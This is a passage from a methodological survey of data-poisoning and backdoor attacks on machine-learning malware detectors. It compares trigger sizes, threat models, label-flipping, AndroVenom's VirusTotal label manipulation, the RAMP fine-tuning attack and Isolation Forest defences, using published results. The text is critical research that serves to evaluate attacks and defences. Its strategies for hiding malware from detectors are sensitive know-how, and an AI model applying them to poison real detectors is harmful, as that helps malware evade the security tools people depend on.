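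Severi and colleagues addressed this problem for EMBER in 2020. They discarded the vast majority of its 2,351 features, which came from hashing, because it is extremely difficult to find file contents that give a hashed feature a chosen value. That left 35 features they could edit directly. Many of these depended on one another, so the researchers also dropped every feature affected by more than one other. Their tool could set the remaining 17 features (0.7% of the vector) together, but their attack was weaker with this restriction.

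Tian and colleagues started from the same 35 features and ended with 16. The number of usable features therefore depends partly on the researchers' tools and on how cautiously they treat dependencies.

Even a usable feature cannot take every value in every file. When Severi and colleagues could not insert a trigger, the file was usually already larger than the size the trigger required. Tian and colleagues, who did not set a target size, report that 84.5% of their 200 altered programs still worked, compared with 58.3% for the earlier attack.

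Side effects may matter less for other feature sets. *PAD* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which side effects did not notably weaken attacks on a refined set of Drebin features. Those were evasion attacks, though, and Drebin's yes-or-no features probably interact less than EMBER's counts and sizes.

Experimenters who have built the files can measure the side effects by running the extractor again. Severi and colleagues did this for PDFs, so the vectors in their training set included whatever else the editing tool had changed. Utomo and colleagues built no such files and instead restricted their triggers to features they judged feasible, which rules out only some impossible vectors.

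### Why trigger sizes have no common unit

Utomo and colleagues define a trigger of size k as a list of k pairs, each a feature and the value the attacker gives it. This size does not measure how many values each feature can take, how many other features the model uses, or how many of those change when someone edits the file.

The Drebin experiment by Severi and colleagues shows how the target can change within a single attack. The full set of roughly 545,000 features was too sparse for their method, so they first selected 991 and used those to compute a 30-feature trigger. They then applied the trigger to the full vectors and trained the victim model on them. The trigger made up 3% of the features in the smaller space and about 0.006% in the larger one.

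Other studies do not count features at all, or count different kinds:

| Study | What the model reads | Reported size of the trigger or change |
|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | 2,351 EMBER features | 8 features |
| Tian and colleagues | 1,507 selected Drebin features | 16 features |
| D’Onghia and colleagues | Raw bytes | 2,000 bytes, or 13 internal features |
| Yang and colleagues, on drift detection | Windows features (BODMAS dataset) | Total magnitude of up to 1 |
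| Yang and colleagues, on drift detection | Android features (AndroZoo dataset) | 500 features |

These units cannot be converted into one another. A limit on magnitude allows many small changes or a few large ones, while a limit on the number of features allows each chosen feature to change by any amount. The last two rows come from one study, so even a single study may need two units when it uses two datasets.

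Trigger size can also mislead within one representation, because a larger trigger may match more ordinary files than a smaller one. On Windows programs, Severi and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of ordinary files already matched the Combined strategy's triggers of up to 32 features. With the Independent strategy, three or four features were enough to create a trigger that no ordinary file matched.

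The share of clean training files that already contain the whole pattern would be a more useful number. Researchers can compute it for bytes, feature values or images, and it has the same meaning in each case, although it does not predict how strongly a model will respond.

### One attack on eight detectors

The broadest evidence on representations comes from the Bi-Iocane experiments, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026. They collected 241,070 Windows programs of at most 1 MB each, about half of them malicious, and split them 7:1:2 into training, validation and test sets with the same mix of malware types in each.

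The researchers trained eight detectors on these files, using the settings that each detector's developers recommend. Before poisoning, every detector classified all 60 targets correctly. The researchers then added poison for all the targets and retrained each detector from scratch. The smallest budget was five poisoned files per target, or 0.004% of the training set for each target and 0.220% for all 60.

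The labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from 13 antivirus engines together. The table gives the share of targets that the poisoned detector misclassified:

| Detector | What it reads | Defender labels, smallest budget | Defender labels, largest budget | 13-engine labels, smallest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER-style | Hand-built statistics | 100% | 100% | 76.67% |
| IMCFN | Image | 91.67% | 100% | 85% |
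| OpcodeTransformer | Opcode sequence | 75% | 98.33% | 80% |
| MalConv2 | Raw bytes | 70% | 100% | 48.33% |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | 68.33% | 93.33% | 50% |
| PE-Miner | File structure | 46.67% | 100% | 38.33% |
| MalGraph | Program graph | 41.67% | 98.33% | 48.33% |
| InceptionV3 | Image | 23.33% | 93.33% | 23.33% |

With Defender labels and the smallest budget, Bi-Iocane fooled the EMBER-style detector on all 60 targets and InceptionV3 on 14. Testing only one of these detectors would have made the attack look either very effective or weak. With the largest budget, the gap between the most and least affected detectors shrank from 77 percentage points to 7.

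The detectors differ in model as well as representation, so the 77-point range can't be attributed to features alone. The two image-based detectors differ by 68 points, almost the whole range, while the two raw-byte detectors differ by less than 2. The kind of input therefore does not determine the result, and much of the spread must come from the model, its training or the way it prepares an image. To separate these causes, the researchers would have to train the same model on several representations, and several models on the same representation, wherever the input format allows it.

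Chance also affects these results. Yang and colleagues do not report how much success rates vary between repeated runs. With labels from 13 engines, MalConv2 misclassified 96.67% of targets at the middle budget but only 70% when the budget doubled. The extra poison may have weakened the attack, but random variation in training seems at least as likely. Differences of 20 or 30 percentage points between detectors are therefore hard to interpret, though a difference of 77 is much harder to explain by chance.

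Which detector is most vulnerable also depends on the labels. The EMBER-style detector was the most vulnerable when Defender supplied the labels, but IMCFN and OpcodeTransformer were both more vulnerable when the 13 engines did. The researchers had to change each file in more places to reverse the verdicts of 13 engines at once, and those changes may affect some representations more than others.

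### Does sparsity explain the differences?

Tian and colleagues propose that malware classifiers are easy to backdoor because large regions of their feature spaces are nearly empty. A model can learn a new rule for such a region without making mistakes on ordinary files. The researchers use two measures to find these regions.

The variation ratio describes a single feature. If N is the number of recorded values and f is how often the most common value occurs, then

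variation ratio = 1 − f / N

If a feature equals 0 in 9,900 of 10,000 programs, its variation ratio is 0.01 and every other value is rare. The researchers first divide the range of each continuous feature into five segments.

Their second measure, a p-value, describes a whole file. A classifier scores each benign file by how unlike the other benign files it is. A file's p-value is the share of benign files that score at least as high as it does. If 50 of 10,000 benign files do, the p-value is 0.005. This p-value does not measure the experiment's statistical significance. The variation ratio depends only on the pre-processed data, whereas the p-value also depends on the classifier that produces the scores.

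Sparsity seems to explain some of the difference in attack success between EMBER and Drebin. Tian and colleagues attacked a neural network on each, with 4-feature triggers in sparse regions and poison equal to about 0.01% of the benign training files. The EMBER network detected 0.22% of triggered malware and the Drebin network 53.4%. Many EMBER features have a wide range of values, most of them rare, whereas a Drebin feature is either 0 or 1. When they increased the Drebin trigger to 32 features, detection fell to 0.47%. The files and the number of features also differed between the two networks, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

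The scaling experiment is better evidence because the researchers deliberately removed sparse regions from EMBER, and the attack became much less effective. A similar treatment weakened the attack less on Drebin, where removing sparse regions means dropping rare features. The researchers kept 968 features, each present in at least 1% of training apps, and 300 poisoned apps still reduced detection to 4.3%.

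However, sparsity cannot explain why two models respond differently to the same features, because each feature's variation ratio is the same for both models. Tian and colleagues found their attacks relatively ineffective against LightGBM on EMBER, and triggers in sparse regions lost their advantage over older triggers. They had used a neural network to help choose the poison, which could account for part of the weakness. But Severi and colleagues, whose attacker could change any feature and inspect the victim model, had found LightGBM easier to attack than a neural network. The attack evidently also affects which model is more vulnerable.

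The variation ratio also does not measure sparsity that arises from combinations of features. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features are each present in half of all files, independently of one another. Each has a variation ratio of 0.5, the highest possible for such a feature, yet only about one file in a million has all 20.

These measures have not explained the Bi-Iocane results, because that attack has no trigger whose features could be scored. One could still compute a p-value for each target under each detector and check whether the most unusual targets were misclassified first. The published success rates alone are not enough for this test.

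### Defences depend on the feature space too

Severi and colleagues tried to remove poison with an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that splits the data again and again on randomly chosen features and flags the files that end up alone after few splits. They assumed that the defender knows the attacker will use important features, so they ran it on the 32 most important ones. The training set contained 6,000 poisoned files:

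| Strategy | Poisoned files removed, LightGBM | Poisoned files removed, EmberNN |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (both versions) | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Combined | 204 | 175 |

For the Independent strategy, the filter also removed between 11,184 and 15,362 benign files, about 4% to 5% of those in the training set. The same algorithm found only about 1% of the poison on the full set of EMBER features, none on Drebin, and 12.5% on Contagio.

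The Isolation Forest's random splits probably explain much of this. If 16 of the 32 selected features belong to the trigger, half of the random choices will land on a trigger feature, compared with fewer than 1% if there are 2,351 features. A paper could therefore report that an Isolation Forest defeats the Independent strategy or is useless against it, depending on feature selection, which happens before both the attack and the defence.

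The feature space also changed the results for Tian and colleagues. On ordinary EMBER features, an Isolation Forest removed none of their 30 poisoned files. After they merged the sparse regions, it removed 1,862 of 2,000, but it also removed 206,043 benign files, more than two thirds of the total, and accuracy on ordinary files fell to 88.1%. The two tests used different amounts of poison, so the removal rates are not strictly comparable. An autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each file's vector and is intended to remove the trigger, raised detection of triggered malware to only 2.2% on the ordinary features but to at least 90% on the merged ones.

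Yang and colleagues ran each of their six defences in the feature space of the detector it protected. With the 13-engine labels and the largest budget, filtering out files with suspicious training losses reduced the attack's success on IMCFN from 100% to 55%. On InceptionV3, the other image-based detector, success rose from 88.33% to 91.67%. With filtering, the average success over all eight detectors was 82.14%, a figure that doesn't show how differently the defence performed on these two.

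### Should every study use the same pipeline?

One might object that it is healthy for each research team to use its own pipeline, because pre-processing is the victim's choice. Companies build different pipelines, and attackers usually cannot see them. If every researcher used EMBER features, the field would learn a lot about those features but little about the products people install.

The objection is right that a single standard is risky, but variety helps a comparison only if researchers vary the pipeline deliberately and run every attack on every version. Readers can then see whether one attack is better on all the pipelines or only on those where features have wide ranges of values.

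The Bi-Iocane study runs one attack on eight pipelines. Running a second attack on the same eight would show whether InceptionV3 is generally hard to poison or only hard for Bi-Iocane. Such tests take a lot of computation. With eight detectors, five budgets and two sources of labels, the 60-target test already requires 80 trained models, without any repeated runs.

A shared test also has to start from files. A trigger that consists of values for EMBER features can't be applied directly to MalConv, which reads bytes. To include such a trigger in the test, researchers must first build working programs that contain it and pass them through each pipeline.

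## Threat models: what the attacker wants, knows and can change

A threat model states every limit on the attacker. For example, an experimenter who builds working files instead of editing feature vectors assumes that the attacker can upload programs but cannot write numbers directly into a company's training set. Two studies can use the same files, features and classifier and still report very different success rates because one let the attacker know or change more.

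Papers often shorten the threat model to a label such as "black-box", which hides most of it. Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, describe their attack as black-box because the attacker knows nothing about the models, yet the same attacker can rewrite labels in the stored training data. Severi and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can query the model but has no control over any label. It is safer to list the assumptions separately:

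- Goal: which errors the attacker wants, and which errors would spoil the attack.
- Knowledge of features: whether the attacker knows what the extractor measures.
- Knowledge of the model: its design and its learned parameters.
- Knowledge of the training data: all of it, a sample, or only a similar public collection.
- Query access: whether the attacker can submit files to the model before the attack, and whether the answer is a score or only a verdict.
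- Control of labels: none, indirect control through antivirus engines, or direct access.
- Control of files: how many files the attacker can supply, and which changes those files allow.
- Training regime: whether the victim trains a new model from scratch or fine-tunes an existing one, which means continuing its training on new files.

The training regime is the victim's choice, but an attack designed for one regime may fail under the other.

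### Most pairs of attackers have no ranking

Give each attacker a level on every axis of knowledge and control, with a higher number for more. Attacker b is at least as strong as attacker a only if

aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every axis i

and both have the same goal and face the same training regime, since neither of those comes in larger and smaller amounts. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it leaves some pairs unranked.

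Many pairs of attackers cannot be ranked by strength. In the experiments of Severi and colleagues, one attacker can set any feature but cannot inspect the victim's model, while another can inspect the model but can set only 17 features. If the six axes of knowledge and control were independent and had just two levels each, there would be 64 possible attackers and 2,016 pairs of them, and only 665 of those pairs, about a third, could be ranked.

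Even when one attacker is known to be at least as strong as another, reported results can rank them the other way round. Let S*(a) be the highest success rate of any attack available to attacker a. If attacker b is at least as strong as a, then S*(a) ≤ S*(b), because b can carry out every attack that a can. But papers report the success rate of the attack they tested, which may be far below S*, so a strong attacker with a poorly chosen attack can score below a weaker one.

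### Taking powers away on EMBER

Severi and colleagues defined five attackers. The unrestricted attacker sees the model and the training data and can set any feature, though only to values that occur in benign training files. The other four each have one restriction. The transfer attacker computes the trigger on a surrogate model, the data-limited attacker sees only 20% of the training data, and the black-box attacker can only query the model. The constrained attacker can change only the 17 features that the researchers' tool could set in a working program. All five know which features the victim uses, and none controls the labels.

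The researchers also combined some of these limits. In the table, lower detection means a stronger attack:

| Attacker | Victim | Strategy | Features in the trigger | Poison rate | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | LightGBM | Independent | Any 8 | 1% | 2.8% |
| Unrestricted | LightGBM | Combined | Any 8 | 1% | 23.7% |
| Unrestricted | LightGBM | Independent | Any 16 | 1% | 0.02% |
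| Unrestricted | LightGBM | Combined | Any 16 | 1% | 0.06% |
| Transfer | LightGBM | Combined | Any 16 | 1% | About 18% |
| Data-limited | LightGBM | Independent | Any 16 | 1% | About 4% |
| Constrained | LightGBM | Independent | 17 editable | 1% | 55.80% |
| Constrained | LightGBM | Combined | 17 editable | 1% | 83.20% |
| Constrained, black-box | LightGBM | Independent | 17 editable | 1% | 44.62% |
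| Constrained, transfer | LightGBM | Not stated | 17 editable | Not stated | 54.53% |
| Constrained, transfer | EmberNN | Not stated | 17 editable | Not stated | 56.76% |
| Constrained, transfer, data-limited | LightGBM | Combined | 17 editable | 1% | About 89% |
| Constrained, transfer, data-limited | LightGBM | Combined | 17 editable | 4% | About 60% |

The unrestricted figures are five-run means from the paper's appendix. The transfer experiment used a trigger of 16 features, so the right comparison for its 18% is the 16-feature Combined result of 0.06%. Without access to the model, the attacker therefore does about 18 percentage points worse. The main text plots the LightGBM results for a trigger of 8 features, and a comparison with the Combined result there, 23.7%, would wrongly suggest that losing access to the model helps the attacker.

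The Combined results on LightGBM at 1% poison come closest to a controlled comparison. Denying the attacker knowledge of the model raised detection from 0.06% to about 18%, while letting the attacker change only 17 features raised it to 83.2%. Under that 17-feature limit, also denying the attacker the model and most of the data raised detection by only 6 more points, perhaps because the attack was already mostly failing. In these experiments, control over the file's features mattered much more than knowledge of the model.

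The limit on features also changed which strategy was better. The Independent strategy has two versions, and the one that picks rare values gives the clearest example. All figures are for 1% poison:

| Triggered malware still detected | EmberNN, any 16 features | EmberNN, 17 editable | LightGBM, any 16 features | LightGBM, 17 editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, rare values | 33.5% | 41.0% | 0.2% | 59.4% |
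| Combined | 11.1% | 84.6% | 0.06% | 83.2% |

On EmberNN, Combined was 22 points stronger when the attacker could set any feature, but 44 points weaker when the attacker could set only 17. With rare values, the restriction also changed which model was more vulnerable. LightGBM was much easier to attack than EmberNN without the restriction, but harder with it. Testing only unrestricted attackers would therefore have led to the wrong choice of strategy for a restricted attacker, at least on EmberNN.

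The constrained figures need some caution because one of them conflicts with the paper's text. For the Independent strategy on LightGBM, the table of defences gives a detection rate of 55.80% under the constrained attacker, who has access to the model's internals. The text gives an average of 44.62% for the same strategy, model and poison rate when the attacker can only query the model, and describes this attacker as slightly weaker. If so, the attacker with access should have reduced detection to below 44.62%. The text also says that the limit to 17 features only slightly reduced the attack's effectiveness, which is hard to reconcile with a rise in detection from 0.02% to 55.80%.

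Severi and colleagues do not explain the gap. The table of defences doesn't give the number of runs it covers, so its figures may come from separate runs in which the attack did badly by chance, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to check. The gap doesn't show that seeing less of the model helps an attacker, because an attacker who sees more of it can still run the query-only attack.

### A backdoor for one author's malware

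In the attacks described so far, the attacker wants the classifier to miss any malware that carries the trigger. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, point out that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's malware but their own. The paper's backdoor is designed to hide one malware family and leave other malware detectable, even when it carries the same trigger. The researchers expected such a narrow backdoor to be harder for a defender to find.

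They tested it on 149,534 Android apps, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. The victim was a neural network with 10,000 features. The attacker added a trigger to benign apps, which kept their correct labels and made up just 0.1% of the training set. The researchers chose ten families to protect in separate experiments and averaged each result over five training runs. Four of the ten show the range:

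| Protected family | Success on the protected family | Success on other malware |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 23.4% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 8.7% |
| Cussul | 91.6% | 66.3% |
| Airpush | 74.2% | 12.3% |

This attacker wants a high number in the first column of results and a low one in the second, but the usual success rate combines the two. Leadbolt accounts for 210 of the 14,775 malware samples, so if its share of the test files is similar, the success rate on all malware with the trigger would be about 10%. A reader who saw only that figure would think the attack had failed, although it hid more than nine in ten Leadbolt apps and left most of the other malware exposed to detection.

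The choice of score can reverse the apparent effect of the attacker's knowledge of the model. When the attacker computed the Leadbolt trigger on a smaller network than the victim's, success rose from 92.7% to 98.5% on Leadbolt, but also from 8.7% to 65.9% on other malware, so the backdoor lost most of its selectivity. For Tencentprotect, another family, the same mismatch reduced success from 95.4% to 90.0% on the family and from 50.0% to 29.1% on other malware. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the attacker values secrecy relative to success on the family.

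The victim's existing data also matters. Companies may have old samples of the protected family, correctly labelled as malware. Yang, Chen and colleagues gave the victim about two thirds of the family's samples, and the attack still succeeded on 88.1% of Leadbolt and 99.6% of Mobisec.

The Jigsaw Puzzle paper tested the attack's secrecy with MNTD, a defence that trains thousands of clean and poisoned models and learns to tell them apart. MNTD's AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor that hides all malware and 0.919 against the Combined attack of Severi and colleagues on EMBER. Against Jigsaw Puzzle it was no higher than 0.557.

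Selectivity alone may not explain the difference in detection. The training data for the EMBER models was 4% poisoned, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for the Jigsaw Puzzle models. The defender also had some idea of which features the ordinary backdoor would use. The Cussul backdoor evaded MNTD even though it also hid about two thirds of other malware. Isolating the effect of the attacker's goal would require comparing a selective and an unselective backdoor with the same poison rate and the same choice of features.

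Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, had an even narrower goal, which was to protect a single malware file. They argued that a company can check every known family after retraining, and so would notice if the classifier no longer detected one of them. For complete success, their attack needed poison equal to 7.5% of the training set on average. This is 75 times the share Jigsaw Puzzle needed, but the ratio doesn't measure relative efficiency because the goals, the data and the required level of success all differ.

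### Who controls the labels

Label flipping gives the attacker the most direct control. Aryal and colleagues flip the labels of 10% and then 20% of the files in each class and retrain eight kinds of model. Their attacker doesn't need to alter any programs, so it doesn't matter where the victim collects files. The attacker does need access to the labels after the files are collected, through a break-in, an insider or a compromised supplier. The researchers concede that attackers are unlikely to have access to training data in most situations.

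A clean-label attacker does not need such access, but depends on the victim taking benign files from places where strangers can upload them. If a company took malware from open feeds but collected benign programs only from vetted sources, the attacker's benign files would never enter the training set.

AndroVenom could still work against that company. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually build Android datasets by taking benign apps from the Google Play Store and only the malicious ones from services such as VirusTotal. AndroVenom makes the antivirus engines flag harmless apps, so these apps enter the dataset with the malware. The attacker never changes the stored labels but can predict how the engines will classify the apps.

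Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all of them, with an average of 13 of 62 engines flagging each app. That average would meet a threshold of five engines but not the 40 that the first EMBER release required. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without the suspicious content, and no engine flagged any of them. This is good evidence that the content caused the labels. After the test, VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at the researchers' request.

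They simulated the poisoning itself to avoid contaminating public data. Since the added content doesn't change the features, the simulation amounts to flipping the labels of benign apps. An intruder with access to the labels could have produced the same training set, so measuring the damage to the model can't show which threat model is more plausible. Only the VirusTotal test provides evidence about that.

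In one experiment the goal was a general loss of accuracy. The training set held about 32,900 apps, and 328 of them (1%) were poison. The researchers reset each model's threshold to keep false alarms at 0.1% of benign apps:

| Malware detected | No poison | 1% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Drebin features | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| Linear SVM, Drebin features | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
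| Boosted trees, Drebin features | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Random forest, MalScan features | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

MalScan builds its features from a graph of the app's function calls. The losses at a 1% poison rate are small compared with the variation between the ten runs, except perhaps for the neural network. The paper's introduction mentions a 15% drop at this rate, but none of the results on the large dataset match it.

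In another experiment, the attacker wanted the classifier to flag one harmless app, TikTok. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of benign apps, five poisoned variants (0.015% of the training set) made four of the five classifiers flag TikTok in every run. With the stricter 0.1% threshold, the linear SVM never flagged it, even after 1,000 variants. The researchers made these variants by editing feature vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could build all of them as working apps and get the engines to flag each one.

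### When the victim fine-tunes

A company that fine-tunes its detector starts from the current model, so an attacker who can query that model learns about the parameters that training will adjust. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation. Its attacker doesn't know the detector's design or parameters but can submit files and read the scores. The attacker can also contribute a limited number of files to the next update, but all labels stay correct.

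RAMP uses the scores to alter benign programs until the detector rates them as likely malware, and then adds a trigger. The programs remain harmless, so they should still get benign labels. During fine-tuning, most of the evidence in these files suggests malware despite the benign label, and an easy way for the model to fit the label is to associate the trigger with benign files.

The researchers collected 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malware, and used 80% for fine-tuning. The victims were MalConv and MalConvGCG, a later version for longer files, both already trained on EMBER. The table gives mean success rates over five runs. The two RAMP variants place the altered bytes in different parts of the file:

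| | MalConv, 1% poison | MalConv, 10% poison | MalConvGCG, 1% poison | MalConvGCG, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger only | 5.5% | 30.5% | 9.6% | 26.7% |
| RAMP, padding | 73.0% | 72.8% | 13.7% | 45.6% |
| RAMP, shift | 65.4% | 76.9% | 13.9% | 37.6% |

With MalConv and 1% poison, RAMP raised the plain trigger's success rate by about 60 percentage points with the shift variant and about 68 with padding. The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 90% for this case, but the means are 73.0% and 65.4%, with standard deviations of about 20 points. With MalConvGCG and 1% poison, the gain of about 4 points is well within the variation between runs. Clean accuracy stayed close to its original level throughout.

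Xin and colleagues conclude that MalConvGCG is the more resistant model, but this depends on the trigger. They added RAMP to PBA, an older attack that searches for an effective fixed trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1%, PBA without RAMP succeeded on 9.8% of malware with MalConv and 64.6% with MalConvGCG. RAMP raised these rates to at least 89% and 99%. With MalPDT, whose trigger varies from file to file, the success rate on MalConvGCG stayed below 2% for the padding variant but rose to 82% for the shift variant.

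This success requires many queries. The search scores 20 candidates in each of 50 rounds, or 1,000 per program, so producing the 320 poisoned programs for a 1% poisoning rate would take about 320,000 queries. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers kept the programs that scored most like malware. If a product returned only a verdict, or limited the number of submissions, this attacker would need another method.

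When a model is fine-tuned, the poison rate also depends on which files are counted. The 320 programs are 1% of the fine-tuning set, but if the original training used 600,000 labelled files, they are about 0.05% of all the training data. Whether the old files dilute the poison depends on how much of the earlier training survives fine-tuning, which the experiment did not measure.

Xin and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so RAMP's results don't show that fine-tuning is more dangerous than training from scratch. Some evidence from images suggests that the difference can be large. Shapira and colleagues report that Feature Collision needed only one poisoned image when the victim adapted an existing network, but more images and an added watermark when the victim trained the whole network. A fair test for malware would compare a victim who fine-tunes an earlier model with one who trains from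 scratch, giving both the same files and letting the attacker query that earlier model in both cases.

### Is a weaker attacker always the better test?

The study with the weakest attacker is reasonable evidence that an attack is possible, since the attack succeeds with little help. Relying on that study to test a defence is a poor choice, because a company rarely knows what its attackers know. Severi and colleagues include an unrestricted attacker for this reason, to show what the attack can do in the worst case for the defender.

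Practical limits also change as tools improve. The 17 editable features reflect what one tool could do with Windows programs in 2020. For Jigsaw Puzzle, Yang, Chen and colleagues collected pieces of benign code that could produce 2,171 of their 10,000 Android features. This took 144 hours, but an attacker would have to do it only once. When triggers were restricted to those features and the side effects of the added code were included, the attack still succeeded on 92.5% of Mobisec and 79.1% of Leadbolt. Although the file formats differ, treating 17 features as a lasting limit on attackers would have been too optimistic.

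But worst-case results give an upper limit on what weaker attackers can do only if the experimenter found the best attack, and nobody can be sure of that. Even the "unrestricted" attack on EmberNN depended heavily on trigger size. With 1% poison and the Combined strategy, detection was 11.1% for a 16-feature trigger and 0.8% for a 128-feature trigger. Stopping the 16-feature attack would therefore show that a defence can withstand one fairly strong attack, but not the worst case.

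The argument for modelling feasible attackers is that a defender who assumes impossible powers may prepare for the wrong attack. On EmberNN, Combined is the better strategy for an unrestricted attacker, but a constrained attacker with no filter to evade would do better with rare values. Shapira and colleagues argue more broadly that the attack by Severi and colleagues is far less effective under real-world limits. Yet they estimate that complete success with their own attack would require uploading a few million files, perhaps through a large botnet, so a threat model can be realistic in some respects and still assume an attacker with very large resources.

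A claim that a poisoning attack is feasible should cover every step from upload to trained model. Lan and colleagues tested the labels on VirusTotal but simulated the poisoning. Xin and colleagues submitted 100 poisoned programs of each variant to VirusTotal and found that only 1% would count as malicious under a five-engine rule. They also checked that 1,000 programs of each variant still had a valid file structure, but did not run them, arguing that the changes preserve behaviour by design. Severi and colleagues did run their poisoned programs, and 25 of 100 benign programs could not carry the LightGBM trigger.

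I would therefore use the strongest available attacker to test a defence and a feasible one to estimate present risk.

Experimenters comparing attacks should remove one attacker capability at a time and keep the strategy, trigger size and poison rate fixed. The threat model should also include the defender's response. When Severi and colleagues filtered EmberNN's training data with an Isolation Forest, detection of triggered malware rose from 41.0% to 99.99% for the rare-value strategy but fell from 84.6% to 80.3% for the Combined strategy. A constrained attacker who expects such a filter would choose Combined, even though it is much weaker than the rare-value strategy when there is no filter.

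## Datasets and labels: how the choice of files changes the result

The choice of files can greatly change an attack's success rate, even when the attacker's powers, the classifier and the poison rate stay the same. In October 2026, Utomo and colleagues ran the same clean-label backdoor on two releases of EMBER, and it succeeded on 77.71% of the malware in one release and 15.74% in the other. When they put the trigger into different benign files, it succeeded on at least 97% in both.

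### One backdoor on two releases of EMBER

The experiments compare eight selectors, which are rules for choosing a trigger's values once its features are fixed. Three come from Severi and colleagues. MinPopulation and CountAbsSHAP are the two versions of their Independent strategy, and CombinedSHAP is their Combined strategy. The other five are new. Every experiment used LightGBM as the victim model and a poison rate of 1%.

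For each selector, the researchers either picked the benign files to poison at random or picked benign files whose features resembled those of malware. They ran every experiment three times. The table gives the mean attack success rate and the standard deviation, in percent:

| Selector | What it favours | EMBER 2018, random files | EMBER2024, random files | EMBER 2018, malware-like files | EMBER2024, malware-like files |
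|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation | Rare values | 77.71 ± 14.52 | 15.74 ± 1.96 | 97.94 ± 0.58 | 99.14 ± 0.06 |
| CountAbsSHAP | A balance of frequency and low influence on the model | 69.68 ± 6.34 | 15.42 ± 0.31 | 98.87 ± 0.21 | 99.04 ± 0.00 |
| CombinedSHAP | Benign-leaning values that occur together | 46.87 ± 8.02 | 7.24 ± 0.57 | 86.86 ± 1.07 | 72.34 ± 17.51 |
| FreqBoundedSigned | Benign-leaning values within a frequency range | 60.74 ± 8.38 | 15.49 ± 0.32 | 95.35 ± 2.51 | 95.79 ± 0.02 |
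| LowSignedSHAP | Benign-leaning values | 74.75 ± 12.59 | 17.43 ± 3.26 | 88.74 ± 0.06 | 93.39 ± 0.15 |
| CorrCountAbsSHAP | Values with low influence that occur together | 28.75 ± 10.83 | 11.38 ± 0.78 | 79.33 ± 18.94 | 98.85 ± 0.59 |
| BenignPrototype | Values from typical benign files | 5.81 ± 1.64 | 2.67 ± 0.06 | 42.66 ± 17.93 | 67.19 ± 19.93 |
| Quantile95 | High values in the observed range | 45.55 ± 8.81 | 9.71 ± 1.77 | 93.74 ± 1.76 | 92.73 ± 5.78 |

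All eight selectors did better on EMBER 2018 than on EMBER2024 when the files were random, but six of the eight did better on EMBER2024 when the files were malware-like. Testing only random files would therefore make the EMBER2024 classifier look much harder to poison, while testing only malware-like files would show little difference for the strongest selectors.

The main contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. MinPopulation's results with random files on EMBER 2018 varied widely, but even a run two standard deviations below the mean would have reached about 49%, three times the EMBER2024 average. Smaller gaps are less certain, and the top three selectors on EMBER 2018 with random files are too close to rank given how much their results varied.

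The dataset probably also changes which selector is better. With random files, CombinedSHAP beat CorrCountAbsSHAP by 18 points on EMBER 2018 and lost to it by 4 points on EMBER2024. The 4-point gap is the more reliable of the two because the EMBER2024 results varied so little between runs.

Utomo and colleagues attribute the advantage of malware-like files to their position near the model's decision boundary, where the trigger helps the model fit the benign label, much as in RAMP. They do not explain why random files worked so much worse on EMBER2024. Its two classes may be further apart, which would make a random benign file less likely to lie near the boundary. Clean accuracy is consistent with this, as it was higher on EMBER2024 (98.52% to 98.85%) than on EMBER 2018 (97.59% to 97.99%), but the test files also differ.

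The files also affected how easily a defender could find the poison. This table gives the share of poisoned files that an Isolation Forest removed, in percent:

| Selector | EMBER 2018, random files | EMBER2024, random files | EMBER 2018, malware-like files | EMBER2024, malware-like files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 |
| CountAbsSHAP | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 99.71 ± 0.41 | 100.00 ± 0.00 |
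| CombinedSHAP | 0.08 ± 0.12 | 1.23 ± 0.71 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.57 ± 0.44 |
| FreqBoundedSigned | 89.00 ± 2.83 | 83.56 ± 6.12 | 90.33 ± 6.72 | 78.87 ± 18.53 |
| LowSignedSHAP | 98.50 ± 0.94 | 98.56 ± 1.09 | 98.63 ± 1.94 | 99.01 ± 1.26 |
| CorrCountAbsSHAP | 3.63 ± 2.30 | 2.81 ± 2.14 | 1.13 ± 1.12 | 10.34 ± 3.13 |
| BenignPrototype | 0.04 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Quantile95 | 26.33 ± 6.72 | 22.79 ± 8.97 | 6.33 ± 5.07 | 29.09 ± 1.77 |

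The selector matters far more than the dataset here. MinPopulation has one of the highest success rates in every column of the first table, but the filter found all of its poison on both datasets. Quantile95 with malware-like files succeeded about equally often on both datasets, but the filter found 6% of its poison on one and 29% on the other. The researchers do not report how often each attack succeeded after the victim retrained on the filtered files.

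### What changed along with the files

It is tempting to read the 62-point gap for MinPopulation as the effect of newer malware. But much else differed between the two experiments:

| | EMBER 2018 | EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Windows programs | 64-bit Windows programs only |
| Dates | 2018 or earlier | September 2023 to December 2024 |
| Features per file | 2,381 | 2,568 |
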